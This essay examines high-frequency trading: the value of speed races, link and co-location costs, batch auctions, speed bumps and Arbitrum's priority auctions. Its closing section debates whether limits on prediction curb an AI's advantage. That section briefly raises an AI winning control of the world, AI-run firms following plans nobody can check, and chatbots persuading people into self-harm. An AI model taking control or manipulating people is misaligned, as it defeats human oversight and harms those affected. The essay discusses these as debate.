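The race to trade on price gaps between the futures and the fund shows what happened to one source of profit as firms became faster. The estimate of $75 million a year is based on data from 2005 to 2011. It counts what a trader would have made by buying the cheaper security and selling the more expensive one whenever the two prices moved far enough apart to cover the cost of trading both. It excludes gaps that lasted less than four milliseconds, because even light could not have travelled between the markets in that time.

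The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, apart from a small rise during the financial crisis. The number of gaps varied a great deal, mostly because some days were more turbulent than others. The total distance the futures price moved up and down in a day explained 87 per cent of the variation. The race was worth $35 million in 2005, the calmest year, and $151 million in 2008, the most volatile.

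*A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) concludes that competition raises the speed a firm needs to catch an opportunity but does not make opportunities smaller or rarer. Tick size probably explains part of this. The futures price moved in steps of 0.25 index points, and the hypothetical trader paid 0.175 points to cross the two spreads. A one-tick jump therefore left a profit of 0.075 points, almost exactly the median, however many firms competed for it. Faster market makers could still have closed most price gaps before anyone traded on them, but up to 2011 they had not.

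The series measures the gains available from speed, not any firm's profit. It does not show how many firms shared those gains or what they paid for their communication links.

### What firms paid to be first

Before 2010, the cables between Chicago and New York zigzagged along railway lines and around mountains. Spread Networks then laid a fibre-optic cable in a nearly straight line for an estimated $300 million, which cut the round trip by three milliseconds. One observer said at the time that any firm trading on prices in both markets had to use the new line to survive.

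By 2013, the best microwave links had made Spread's cable obsolete for the fastest traders, because microwaves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass fibre.

| Link between Chicago and New York | Round trip |
|---|---|
| Older fibre-optic cables | 16 milliseconds |
| Spread Networks' cable, 2010 | 13 milliseconds |
| Early microwave links | 10 milliseconds |
| Best microwave links by 2013 | 8.5 milliseconds |
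| Light in a straight line | 7.9 milliseconds |

In 2017 the network company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for $127 million, less than half what the cable had reportedly cost to build. The cable still worked as well as when it was new, but much of its value had come from being the fastest route.

By 2013 firms could hope to save only another 0.6 milliseconds on this route, but they could still save time elsewhere. Some tried shortwave radio across oceans, or hollow fibre, in which light travels almost as fast as through air. Firms rarely publish what such links cost. Others worked on the last few metres inside the exchange's building. According to Budish and colleagues, Nasdaq once offered four levels of co-location, and the most expensive was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much. By 2025 some firms in European futures were building their trading rules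 into chips to react in less than a microsecond.

Some of the newest spending is on blockchains, shared ledgers that record transactions in batches called blocks. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how competing blockchains are shortening the time between blocks. This could soon matter for ordinary shares, because in September 2026 the SEC temporarily allowed American shares to trade as digital tokens on public blockchains, under certain conditions.

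### What exchanges charge for speed

Exchanges collect part of what firms spend on speed. Budish and colleagues estimated from company accounts and regulatory filings that the three main American exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million in 2015 from fast data feeds, co-location and connections. Nasdaq's income from co-location and connections had been growing by about 16 per cent a year. They assumed growth of 10 per cent a year after 2015, which gives $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

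The same exchanges charged very little for trading itself, about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side. An investor can buy the same share on any of them, so an exchange that raises its trading fee loses orders to the others. But a firm that wants to win races on Nasdaq can buy a place beside Nasdaq's computers only from Nasdaq.

Exchanges still cannot charge so much that they take the whole prize. Trading firms can respond by moving their offers to another exchange, and investors will follow the best offers. In the economists' model, with M exchanges and N equally fast firms, the exchanges together get less than this share of the prize:

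M / ((M − 1) × (N − 1))

For three exchanges and six firms, the limit is 3/(2 × 5), or 30 per cent. If the exchanges' income from speed grew by 10 per cent a year from 2015, it was about $0.9 billion to $1.05 billion in 2018, roughly a third of the estimated $2.8 billion prize. That is slightly above the limit, but the income and prize figures are both rough, and many customers buy fast data for reasons other than sniping.

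In this case of the model, trading firms keep at least 70 per cent of the prize before they pay for their own equipment. Their payments to exchanges reduce their profits but do not waste resources, because the money only changes hands. But building a second row of radio towers beside the first uses up steel and engineers' time, and investors gain little from it.

### Did the industry's revenue collapse?

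The most widely quoted estimates of HFT revenue come from Tabb Group, a consultancy. Revenue fell from $7.2 billion at its peak in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013). Markets Media reports that Tabb later put revenue from share trading at $1.1 billion in 2016 and projected $900 million for 2017.

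Competition may not explain all of this fall, because markets also became much calmer after the financial crisis. Nearly nine tenths of the fall up to 2016 had already happened by 2012. The analyst Richard Repetto told Markets Media that HFT results depended heavily on volatility and that changes in market structure had not caused the decline. Larry Tabb, the consultancy's founder, thought calm markets were only part of the story. In Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble*, he expected that revenue might recover to $1 billion or $1.5 billion if volatility returned to normal, but not to $2 billion or $3 billion. CFA Institute's *What Fintech Can Learn from Decline and Reinvention of High-Frequency Trading* (2017) reports the same disagreement and adds that lower profits were leading to consolidation in the industry.

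The futures-fund race was worth more than four times as much in 2008 as in 2005, which supports the view that volatility matters a great deal. But these data cannot show how much of the industry's decline volatility explains, because competition may have reduced market makers' income from spreads even if the profits available from sniping stayed the same.

Tabb's figures are also hard to reconcile with the estimate that sniping in American shares was worth $2.8 billion in 2018, which is about three times the revenue that Tabb projected for all high-frequency share trading in 2017. Banks' trading desks and other firms that Tabb may not have counted could have earned some of the difference. But it seems at least as likely that the London rate is too high for American shares, or that Tabb missed much of the industry's revenue, which private firms don't have to publish.

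Revenue did not keep falling everywhere after 2017. Virtu's trading income in 2025 was almost five times its 2014 level, although mergers account for part of the increase.

Jonathan Brogaard and Corey Garriott studied the effects of competition more directly by examining Alpha, a new Canadian exchange that 11 HFT firms joined over four years. As more firms joined, Alpha's spreads approached those of the larger Toronto exchange, and other traders' costs fell. In the sniping model, by contrast, an extra fast firm leaves the spread unchanged. The newcomers evidently competed partly by offering better prices, which gives some of the potential gain to investors instead of spending it on faster links.

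Ekkehart Boehmer, Dan Li and Gideon Saar found that HFT firms in Canada followed three main kinds of strategy. A new firm may therefore take income from rivals with similar strategies and barely affect the rest. This could help explain how some firms stay profitable in an industry with many competitors.

### Smaller profits in cryptocurrency

Competition among cryptocurrency traders seems to have reduced the profit on each trade. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) studied traders who exchange one currency for another through a third. For example, it is sometimes cheaper to turn bitcoin into dogecoin and then into ether than to buy ether directly with bitcoin. The exchanges do not publish traders' identities, so the researchers searched for pairs of trades that matched closely in time and quantity.

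They found about 402 million likely pairs on Binance, a very large exchange, between 2017 and 2023. After trading fees, these earned $31.2 million, or about 8 cents per pair. Almost 2 million pairs on Kraken, a smaller exchange, earned $975,000. Over the years, the gap between the two trades in a pair fell to 10 milliseconds or less, and the typical profit shrank.

In the futures-fund race, competition made the price gaps close faster but did not make them smaller. In cryptocurrency, the gaps also became smaller. More competition among these traders may be the cause, but the markets were also maturing, and prices may have aligned better for other reasons. The researchers chose their matching rules partly by checking which ones produced profitable pairs, so they probably missed many failed attempts. True profits may have been even lower, especially after the cost of computers and staff.

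Traders' net profit can rise even when their gross profit falls, as happened on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In July 2025 Base began to process transactions every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. When two traders' orders are waiting for the same block, the one that offers the higher fee goes first. Shorter waits made this less common, so traders had less reason to offer high fees. Jia and Yu compared one large trading pool on Base with trading on a similar blockchain that had not changed its speed. Traders' gross profit from stale prices on Base fell by about 29 per cent, but they saved so much on fees that their net profit rose by 40 per cent.

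This result covers only four months, and the "net" figure subtracts blockchain fees but not the cost of the traders' own equipment. If the higher profits last, traders will probably spend more on reaching the blockchain first, as firms spent more on speed between Chicago and New York.

### Forecasts or faster links?

Once the leading firms all have links close to the speed of light, they might compete on forecasts instead. A good enough forecast can make up for a slower link. A firm that correctly expects the futures price to jump in ten milliseconds can buy the fund before the firm with the fastest link has anything to react to.

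Directional bets are the largest part of high-speed share trading in Japan, which is some evidence that forecasts matter. But short-term forecasts can lose most of their value within milliseconds, so they are useful only to firms that can act on them quickly.

HFT firms probably compete on both speed and forecasting. Building simple rules into chips gives a firm an advantage when the signal is obvious, while slower software can look for patterns that are harder to find. It is hard to tell whether the balance has moved towards machine-learned forecasts, because firms do not publish what they spend on each approach or what they earn from it.

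Competition can also use up the gains from forecasting. Firms must pay for data, computers and researchers, and rivals may discover the same pattern. Standard machine-learning methods did about equally well in the tests on American shares, so a firm using one of them would have little that its rivals could not copy. Once several firms act on the same pattern, the first to trade moves the price, so they compete on speed again. A firm with unusual data or a much better model could stay ahead for longer, but only until others learned to make the same forecast.

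## How market rules can reduce the value of speed

A one-microsecond lead can win a race only because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. An exchange could instead collect orders and fill them together, briefly delay some of them, or sell the right to go first. Each of these rules has been tried in some markets.

### Trading in batches

Cramton and colleagues proposed replacing the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. Each auction would work like this:

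1. For 100 milliseconds, traders send, change and cancel ordinary limit orders. Nobody sees the new orders until the interval ends.
2. The exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and sell at each possible price, and finds the price at which the two quantities match.
3. Everyone who trades does so at that one price. If too many orders sit exactly at the price, those left over from earlier auctions go first. Orders from the same interval have equal priority, whichever microsecond they arrived in.
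4. The exchange publishes the result. Unfilled orders stay in the book for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

Suppose each interval lasts τ, and a fast trader can respond to news δ sooner than a slow one. Both can respond before the auction if news arrives early in the interval, and neither can if it arrives at the very end. The fast trader has an advantage only when news arrives in between, too late for the slow trader to respond but not for the fast one. This window lasts δ, so if news arrives at random times, a fraction δ/τ of it falls in the window.

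For a 100-millisecond interval and a lead of 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds), δ/τ is 0.1/100, or one in a thousand. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day in the London data, so news would fall inside the window about once every two days. With a lead of 10 microseconds, that drops to about once every 19 trading days. The auctions work only if the interval is much longer than the lead. If they took place every 200 microseconds, a 100-microsecond lead would still help with half of all news.

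Even inside the window, fast traders would have to compete on price. In the earlier example, a market maker was offering 1,000 shares of a fund at $112.01 when news raised their value to $112.22. Suppose the market maker hears too late to cancel, but nine faster firms can still send orders. A firm that bids $112.01 will lose to one that bids $112.02, so the bids rise to about $112.21. That becomes the auction price, because the firms together want 9,000 shares and only 1,000 are for sale. The market maker loses about $10 instead of $210. If only one firm were fast enough to bid, though, it could still buy at $112.01 because no rival would push up the price.

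Some fast trading firms oppose frequent batch auctions. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), a paper from the large market maker Citadel Securities, argues that traders would see no firm offers and would have to wait for the next auction to learn whether they had traded. It also argues that market makers would find it harder to control their risk, and that traders would have a reason to ask for more shares than they wanted if the exchange divided shares among orders at the same price in proportion to their size.

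These costs grow with the length of the interval. In *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate that an interval of a few seconds is best for a typical large American share. They also show that batches can even help snipers if market makers cannot change their prices before the deadline. Some automated cryptocurrency pools, which set prices by formula, keep the same price for about 12 seconds while traders watch newer prices elsewhere. Updating every second would reduce the average price movement that builds up before each update by 84.5 per cent.

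### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange, the world's 15th largest, used to hold auctions throughout the day. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market worked better overall as a result. The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Until then, it had been the only major market to run such auctions during regular trading, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The newspaper also reported that Taiwanese shares had just lost $340 billion in value in a two-week sell-off. Because the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere, a simple before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence of the switch's effect.

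Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, therefore matched each of 100 large Taiwanese companies with a similar one in South Korea, where trading rules had not changed. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst of the turmoil. The table shows how Taiwanese shares changed relative to the Korean ones.

| Measure | Change after the switch to continuous trading |
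|---|---|
| Adverse selection (price movement against the market maker within 15 seconds) | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | −10.9% |
| Investors' trading costs | +5.1% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |

The model of sniping predicts the rise in adverse selection. Market makers' other costs may have fallen because they could now adjust their positions at any moment instead of every five seconds. The estimates come from separate regressions and are not exactly consistent. Taken literally, they imply that the fall in other costs slightly outweighed the rise in adverse selection. But the simple averages for Taiwan are consistent, and they also imply that trading costs rose by about 5 per cent. Costs rose most clearly in the busiest third of shares and did not change in the quietest third.

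Citadel Securities reached the opposite conclusion by comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong in the year before and the year after the switch. It found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, and that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, which is only about 0.1 to 0.2 basis points of the value traded. The firm had no direct measure of the spread before the switch, so it inferred the lower estimate from how much prices moved over two minutes. Indriawan and colleagues estimated trading costs from the trades themselves and compared similar companies, so their result deserves more weight.

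Even so, Taiwan is an imperfect guide to what batch auctions would do elsewhere. Its auctions were five seconds apart rather than a tenth of a second. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers, while the average FTSE 100 race earned 1.2 basis points. Many of the small races seen in London would be unprofitable there, so continuous trading may increase adverse selection more in markets without such a tax.

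### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but add a short delay, known as a speed bump. IEX, an American share exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay applies equally to a firm trying to buy a stale offer and to the firm that posted it and is trying to cancel, so by itself it would not change who wins the race.

The delay matters because IEX does not apply it to its own computers. Some orders on IEX follow the best prices on other exchanges, and IEX updates them without delay. When a price changes elsewhere, IEX moves these orders to the new price while a sniper's message is still held up. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) describes protecting standing orders as the delay's main purpose. A head start of 350 microseconds is long by the standards of the London races. But IEX does not update ordinary offers at a fixed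 price, so their owners still have to race to cancel them.

An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take a standing offer, but not messages that cancel one. If the delay is one millisecond, a market maker that receives news half a millisecond after its fastest rival can still cancel its offer before the rival's order reaches it. Fast snipers object because the rule removes much of the speed advantage they paid for. Slower investors also have reason to object, because an offer they can see may disappear while their order waits. In 2020 the SEC rejected a Cboe-owned exchange's proposal for such a delay, which would have lasted up to four milliseconds.

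Speed bumps can also penalise participants who do not compete on speed. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026), a telecommunications paper, argues that delaying everyone to match the slowest participant makes the whole system as slow as its most distant member. This problem is smaller among firms with servers in the same building than on a network that spans the world.

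### Selling the right to go first

The blockchain Arbitrum uses a much longer asymmetric delay, which traders can pay to avoid. It used to process transactions in the order they arrived. Random delays on the way to its computers made a slightly faster connection less useful than on an exchange, so traders sent many copies of each transaction, hoping one would arrive first. The failed copies cost them fees and took up space on the network.

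In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions priority for one minute at a time. Traders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For the next minute, the winner's transactions go straight into the queue, while everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The money goes to a treasury controlled by holders of Arbitrum's digital token, who also vote on the network's rules.

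Capponi and Zhu model the earlier race as a Tullock contest, in which traders spend money on extra copies instead of faster links. When the platform auctions a head start, traders who lose the auction have less reason to race, so total spending on copies falls. Traders bid the difference between what they expect to earn with the head start and without it, so some of the money they used to waste on copies goes to the platform.

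To test this, the economists compared Arbitrum with four other blockchains for two months before and after the change. Identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other became less common on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, and the platform's revenue rose. In the data for Arbitrum alone, these repeated transactions fell by roughly 36 to 44 per cent after adjusting for trading activity and fees. Because only Arbitrum changed its rules, something else that happened to it at the same time could explain part of the fall.

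A longer study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), found less encouraging results. It followed 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. Three bidders won 99.74 per cent of them: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that resells priority to other traders. About 30 per cent of the transactions sent with priority failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell only from 13.8 to 12.6 per cent. Traders may well have sent fewer identical copies, as the earlier study found, and still made many attempts that failed.

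Messias and Torres also compared what the winners paid with the profits from trades made with priority. Most of these profits came from price gaps between Arbitrum and large cryptocurrency exchanges. The table gives both amounts in ether, the currency used for the auctions.

| Auction winner | Paid for priority | Trading profit before that payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
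| Wintermute | 1,079 | 2,267 | 48% |
| Selini Capital | 1,009 | 2,648 | 38% |
| Kairos and its customers | 301 | 666 | 45% |

Arbitrum's treasury received just over 40% of the measured profit, and traders kept the rest. The treasury's true share is probably lower, because the researchers could not detect every profitable trade. Timeboost changed who received the profit from being first but did not remove that profit, and someone on the other side still traded at an out-of-date price.

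The treasury's share also depended on at least two serious bidders competing, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid. In February 2026 Kairos began offering a dedicated service for trading on these price gaps. Wintermute and Selini could then buy priority for single transactions through Kairos instead of bidding against each other for a whole minute. Kairos soon won about 91 per cent of auctions, and the average price fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* suggests that resale was attractive partly because traders have to bid before they know what opportunities the next minute will bring.

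Arbitrum's operators responded by changing the rules again. Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* set out a minimum bid that would adjust every minute from 27 April 2026, partly to raise more revenue. A later proposal, described on the voting site Goverland, would abolish the auction and give priority to whoever attaches the highest fee to a transaction, with 97 per cent of the new fees going to the treasury. If token holders adopted it, even fast traders would lose the value of what they had invested in winning Timeboost auctions.

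### Why most exchanges still trade continuously

Since Taiwan's switch, all the largest share markets have used continuous trading as standard, although most also hold an auction at the open and the close. Some European venues run periodic auctions during the day, but they compete with continuous order books elsewhere. In 2021, Cboe won permission to hold such auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American exchanges, but planned to keep that exchange's continuous order book open alongside them. IEX's speed bump also applies on only one of many exchanges. A trader who dislikes any of these designs can usually trade the same share elsewhere.

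Exchanges have little reason to lead a change, because they sell fast data and connections to the firms in the race. Sniping also adds to trading volume, on which exchanges charge fees. In Budish and his colleagues' model, a single exchange that adopted batch auctions would attract business and make money. But its rivals could copy it, and competition would then push trading fees down to cost and leave no exchange with income from speed. Each may therefore prefer to keep the present system. Exchanges have more reason to adopt an auction for priority, because they keep the proceeds.

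Investors are unlikely to demand new rules, because sniping costs most of them too little to notice. The few trading firms that share the profits have good reason to defend the current rules. Budish expects that a regulator could end the race for speed by requiring batch auctions on every exchange. He thinks a smaller intervention might also work if it made it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt them first.

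## Do limits on prediction remove an AI's advantage over people?

The argument from trading to AI is a reply to people who think that an unpredictable world would hold back even a very capable machine. The debate between them often runs together three claims:

- **Equal limits:** the same ceiling on forecasting applies to people and machines.
- **Equal performance:** people and machines forecast about equally well.
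- **Equal outcomes:** people and machines do about equally well when they compete.

An AI can outperform people even when both face the same limit on prediction. The rules of chess set the same limit on how well anyone can play, but machines come much closer to it than people do. An AI that predicts no better than people can also get better results by acting faster. In the earlier random-walk example, traders with delays of one second and one millisecond forecast next year's price equally badly, but the faster one could still make money by trading at out-of-date prices.

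### Do long-range plans reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead, though they accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. Errors in forecasting a complicated system grow with the horizon, until greater skill gives no advantage because even the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as the average weather for the time of year.

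They class designing a bridge, or choosing shares to hold for a week, as a short-term goal, and raising a company's value over ten years as a long-term one. HFT is short-term by this definition, so they would expect machines to succeed at it.

As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
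|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders scored lower than doctors and economists, although many leaders earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

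The scores are weak evidence for this. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful traits, such as charisma, would produce the same pattern. If leadership depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, someone three standard deviations above average overall will typically be only 3/√12, or 0.87, standard deviations above average on each trait, which is almost exactly the score of chief executives at large companies. More intelligence would still make such a person a better leader. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, although larger companies presumably need longer plans and involve more people.

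A critic of the essay objected that chaos eventually wipes out what a forecaster knows about a system that stays within fixed bounds, but wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods and are still far from any ceiling. Barak answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and that a fairly simple forecast captures them about as well as a complicated one. The rest is noise, which disrupts complicated rules more than simple ones. The critic replied that some processes are much slower than others, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

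Barak's answer may be right about forecasts, but it does not settle who would have the advantage. Suppose two firms of the same size are equally unable to predict their market ten years ahead, but one makes slightly better decisions and so grows 1 per cent faster each month. After ten years it will be 3.3 times as large as the other, provided it has somewhere to reinvest its profits. HFT firms can't grow like this for long on sniping alone, because the total profit available from sniping does not grow with the money they invest.

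Another critic argued that an AI might need to see only one step further than its opponent. For example, an army that could forecast the weather one day further ahead might win a war. This is possible where the winner takes everything, as in a single race for a stale quote. But the second and third fastest firms in Stockholm also earned good money, so a small lead does not always bring all the profit. The argument also assumes that the AI forecasts better at the horizon that matters, while HFT is supposed to illustrate the case where it does not.

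### A human-led firm with AI tools

Barak and Edelman also object to comparing an AI with an unaided person. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. To win control of the world, an AI would have to beat people who had powerful tools of their own.

In the human-led firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that nobody could explain or check partway through, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of what will happen many moves later. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would work outside games, because unexpected events would keep disrupting them. They also doubt that a company's board would trust one blindly.

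AI Impacts accepts that the gap between the two firms may be smaller than people expect, but sees no reason to think it would be close to zero. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

The critic who had objected to the use of chaos also doubted that people could tell their tools precisely what to do, since it is hard to define "prevent hacking" in a way that covers everything an attacker might try. Barak replied that hacking is fairly well defined, because experts already catalogue software weaknesses and can test whether an attack works. He expected attackers and defenders to have similar tools, so neither side would gain a decisive advantage. The critic granted that hacking was a poor example but thought the problem would be worse elsewhere, because nobody can run a quick test to show that defences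 against biological attack are complete.

High-frequency trading fits Barak and Edelman's picture of the human-led firm well, because programs make the trades but people direct them and keep the profits. The example therefore shows that a fast machine can beat a slow person, but it doesn't show whether a firm with no people would beat one that used the same machines under human direction. That would depend on how often the human-led firm had to wait for someone to decide.

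### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, argued that chaos puts a low limit on how skilled anyone can become at some tasks. They illustrated this with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks with radii of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm between them.

Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a tiny distance ε. The uncertainty grows at each bounce:

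1. Two balls on parallel paths a distance ε apart hit the disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is round, its surface faces a different direction at each point. The difference is an angle of at least ε/R.
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2ε/R apart.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least L × 2ε/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5ε.

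After N bounces, the uncertainty is therefore at least 5ᴺ × ε. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk might miss it. Better instruments would not let us predict many more bounces, because quantum mechanics makes a particle's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

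The number of bounces that a player can foresee grows only with the logarithm of the precision:

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only 1.4 bounces. Even so, a machine that measured to a thousandth of a millimetre would predict about three times as far ahead as a person who measured to one millimetre. Both would face the same limit of about 12 bounces, but the machine would get much closer to it.

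A machine could also win without predicting any further ahead than people can. AI Impacts notes that it could beat them at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Good human players already do the latter by catching the ball on a flipper, taking aim, and sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

If a player could measure the ball's position and correct its path at regular intervals, faster reactions would greatly reduce the precision needed. To keep the error below 2 cm, a player who corrected the path every six bounces would need to measure the position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, while one who corrected it every two bounces would need to measure only to within 0.8 millimetres. Reacting three times as often would therefore reduce the error as much as measuring 625 times more precisely.

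Real pinball does not allow corrections between the disks, but many other activities do. Controlling the weather by seeding clouds, for example, would require adjusting the plan every day as new errors grew. Control sometimes requires no forecast. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, even though the pendulum swings chaotically when left alone.

The pinball example supports the trading argument's claim that speed can be valuable when nobody can predict far ahead. But speed helps only if the player can act between measurements and the action has a predictable effect. If every nudge sent the ball in a random direction, a fast player would gain nothing from speed.

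### How close are people to the limit?

People plan successfully despite chaos, so chaos does not make planning useless. This does not show that an AI would plan much better than people, because people may already have found most of the patterns that help.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala quotes Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that uncertainty builds up as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Lawrence thinks this limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts the limit but doubts that people are close to it.

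Some of the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His early research found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In a later contest, a small group he called superforecasters did much better than everyone else. After a year, their average Brier score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other forecasters. The Brier score measures forecasting error. On the scale used here, 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.5. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

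The ordinary forecasters were evidently well short of the limit. Superforecasters might have been close to it, however, and the most specific published prediction about AI assumes that trained people are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no forecaster could avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They expect human performance on these tasks to be close to the limit already, and make two predictions:

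- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are especially confident about teams of people with simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

They admit that it is unclear how much an AI could gain from avoiding people's minor weaknesses before these predictions would count as wrong. These well-known weaknesses include overconfidence in forecasts and impatience in arguments.

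The essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that people can easily mistake a limit on human prediction for a limit on all prediction. People's methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90 per cent. A long period without progress is therefore poor evidence that no further progress is possible. But a protein's shape depends on fairly stable physical laws, while an election can be decided by a scandal that has not happened yet, so a similar improvement in political forecasting is far from certain.

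The essay also argues that the prediction about persuasion is already failing, and cites a 2025 experiment in which an AI given personal details about its opponents usually out-argued people in debates. But changing someone's mind in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar objection to earlier tests, in which people risked at most a £20 bonus. The essay's more relevant examples are people who seriously harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, though these cases cannot show whether an AI is more persuasive than a trained person would have been.

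*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticises the standard division of forecasting error into reducible and irreducible parts. How much error seems irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. For example, jumps in the price of the S&P 500 fund look random only to someone who cannot see the futures price in Chicago.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position between the two sides. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he expects AI to struggle with complex systems, as people do, because nobody can collect enough data about them. But he also thinks AI can sometimes forecast more accurately than people.

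By July 2026, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on one leading test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts in that comparison are two years old and cover different questions. Even exact parity would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict only that AI will not get far ahead.

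### How much could a perfect forecaster gain?

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how far ahead of people AI could get. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may be near the limit of prediction. In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had errors only 3 per cent smaller than those of a simple statistical model for American football games, and 6 per cent smaller for films' box-office takings.

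Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example because leagues try to keep games close through salary caps and rules that share out new players. Moving from the simple model to the prediction market improved forecasts half as much as learning how good the two teams were. Compared with a naive guess, expert forecasters in geopolitics have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the markets did in sport. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best people.

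To estimate the size of the gain, Alexander assumes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. His comparisons include the step from simple models to prediction markets and AI's lead over people at chess. On that assumption, if a market of skilled human forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent, depending on the comparison. He calls the method rough and says he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic.

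A gain of four percentage points could be very profitable. Suppose an AI gives half of such events a 64 per cent chance and the other half 36 per cent, and is right about these chances. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent will be ones it rated at 64 per cent, so its average forecast for them will be 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54 per cent. This AI would pick the right side of an even bet 64 per cent of the time, while Virtu makes money on 51 or 52 per cent of its trades. But Virtu can trade millions of times a day, and no prediction market offers nearly as many separate questions.

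### Where high-frequency trading enters the debate

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow human reactions are irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they expect people to build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. HFT firms already work this way, so their success is not evidence against this view. The view would have a problem if people could not separate the fast parts of an activity from the decisions they wanted to keep.

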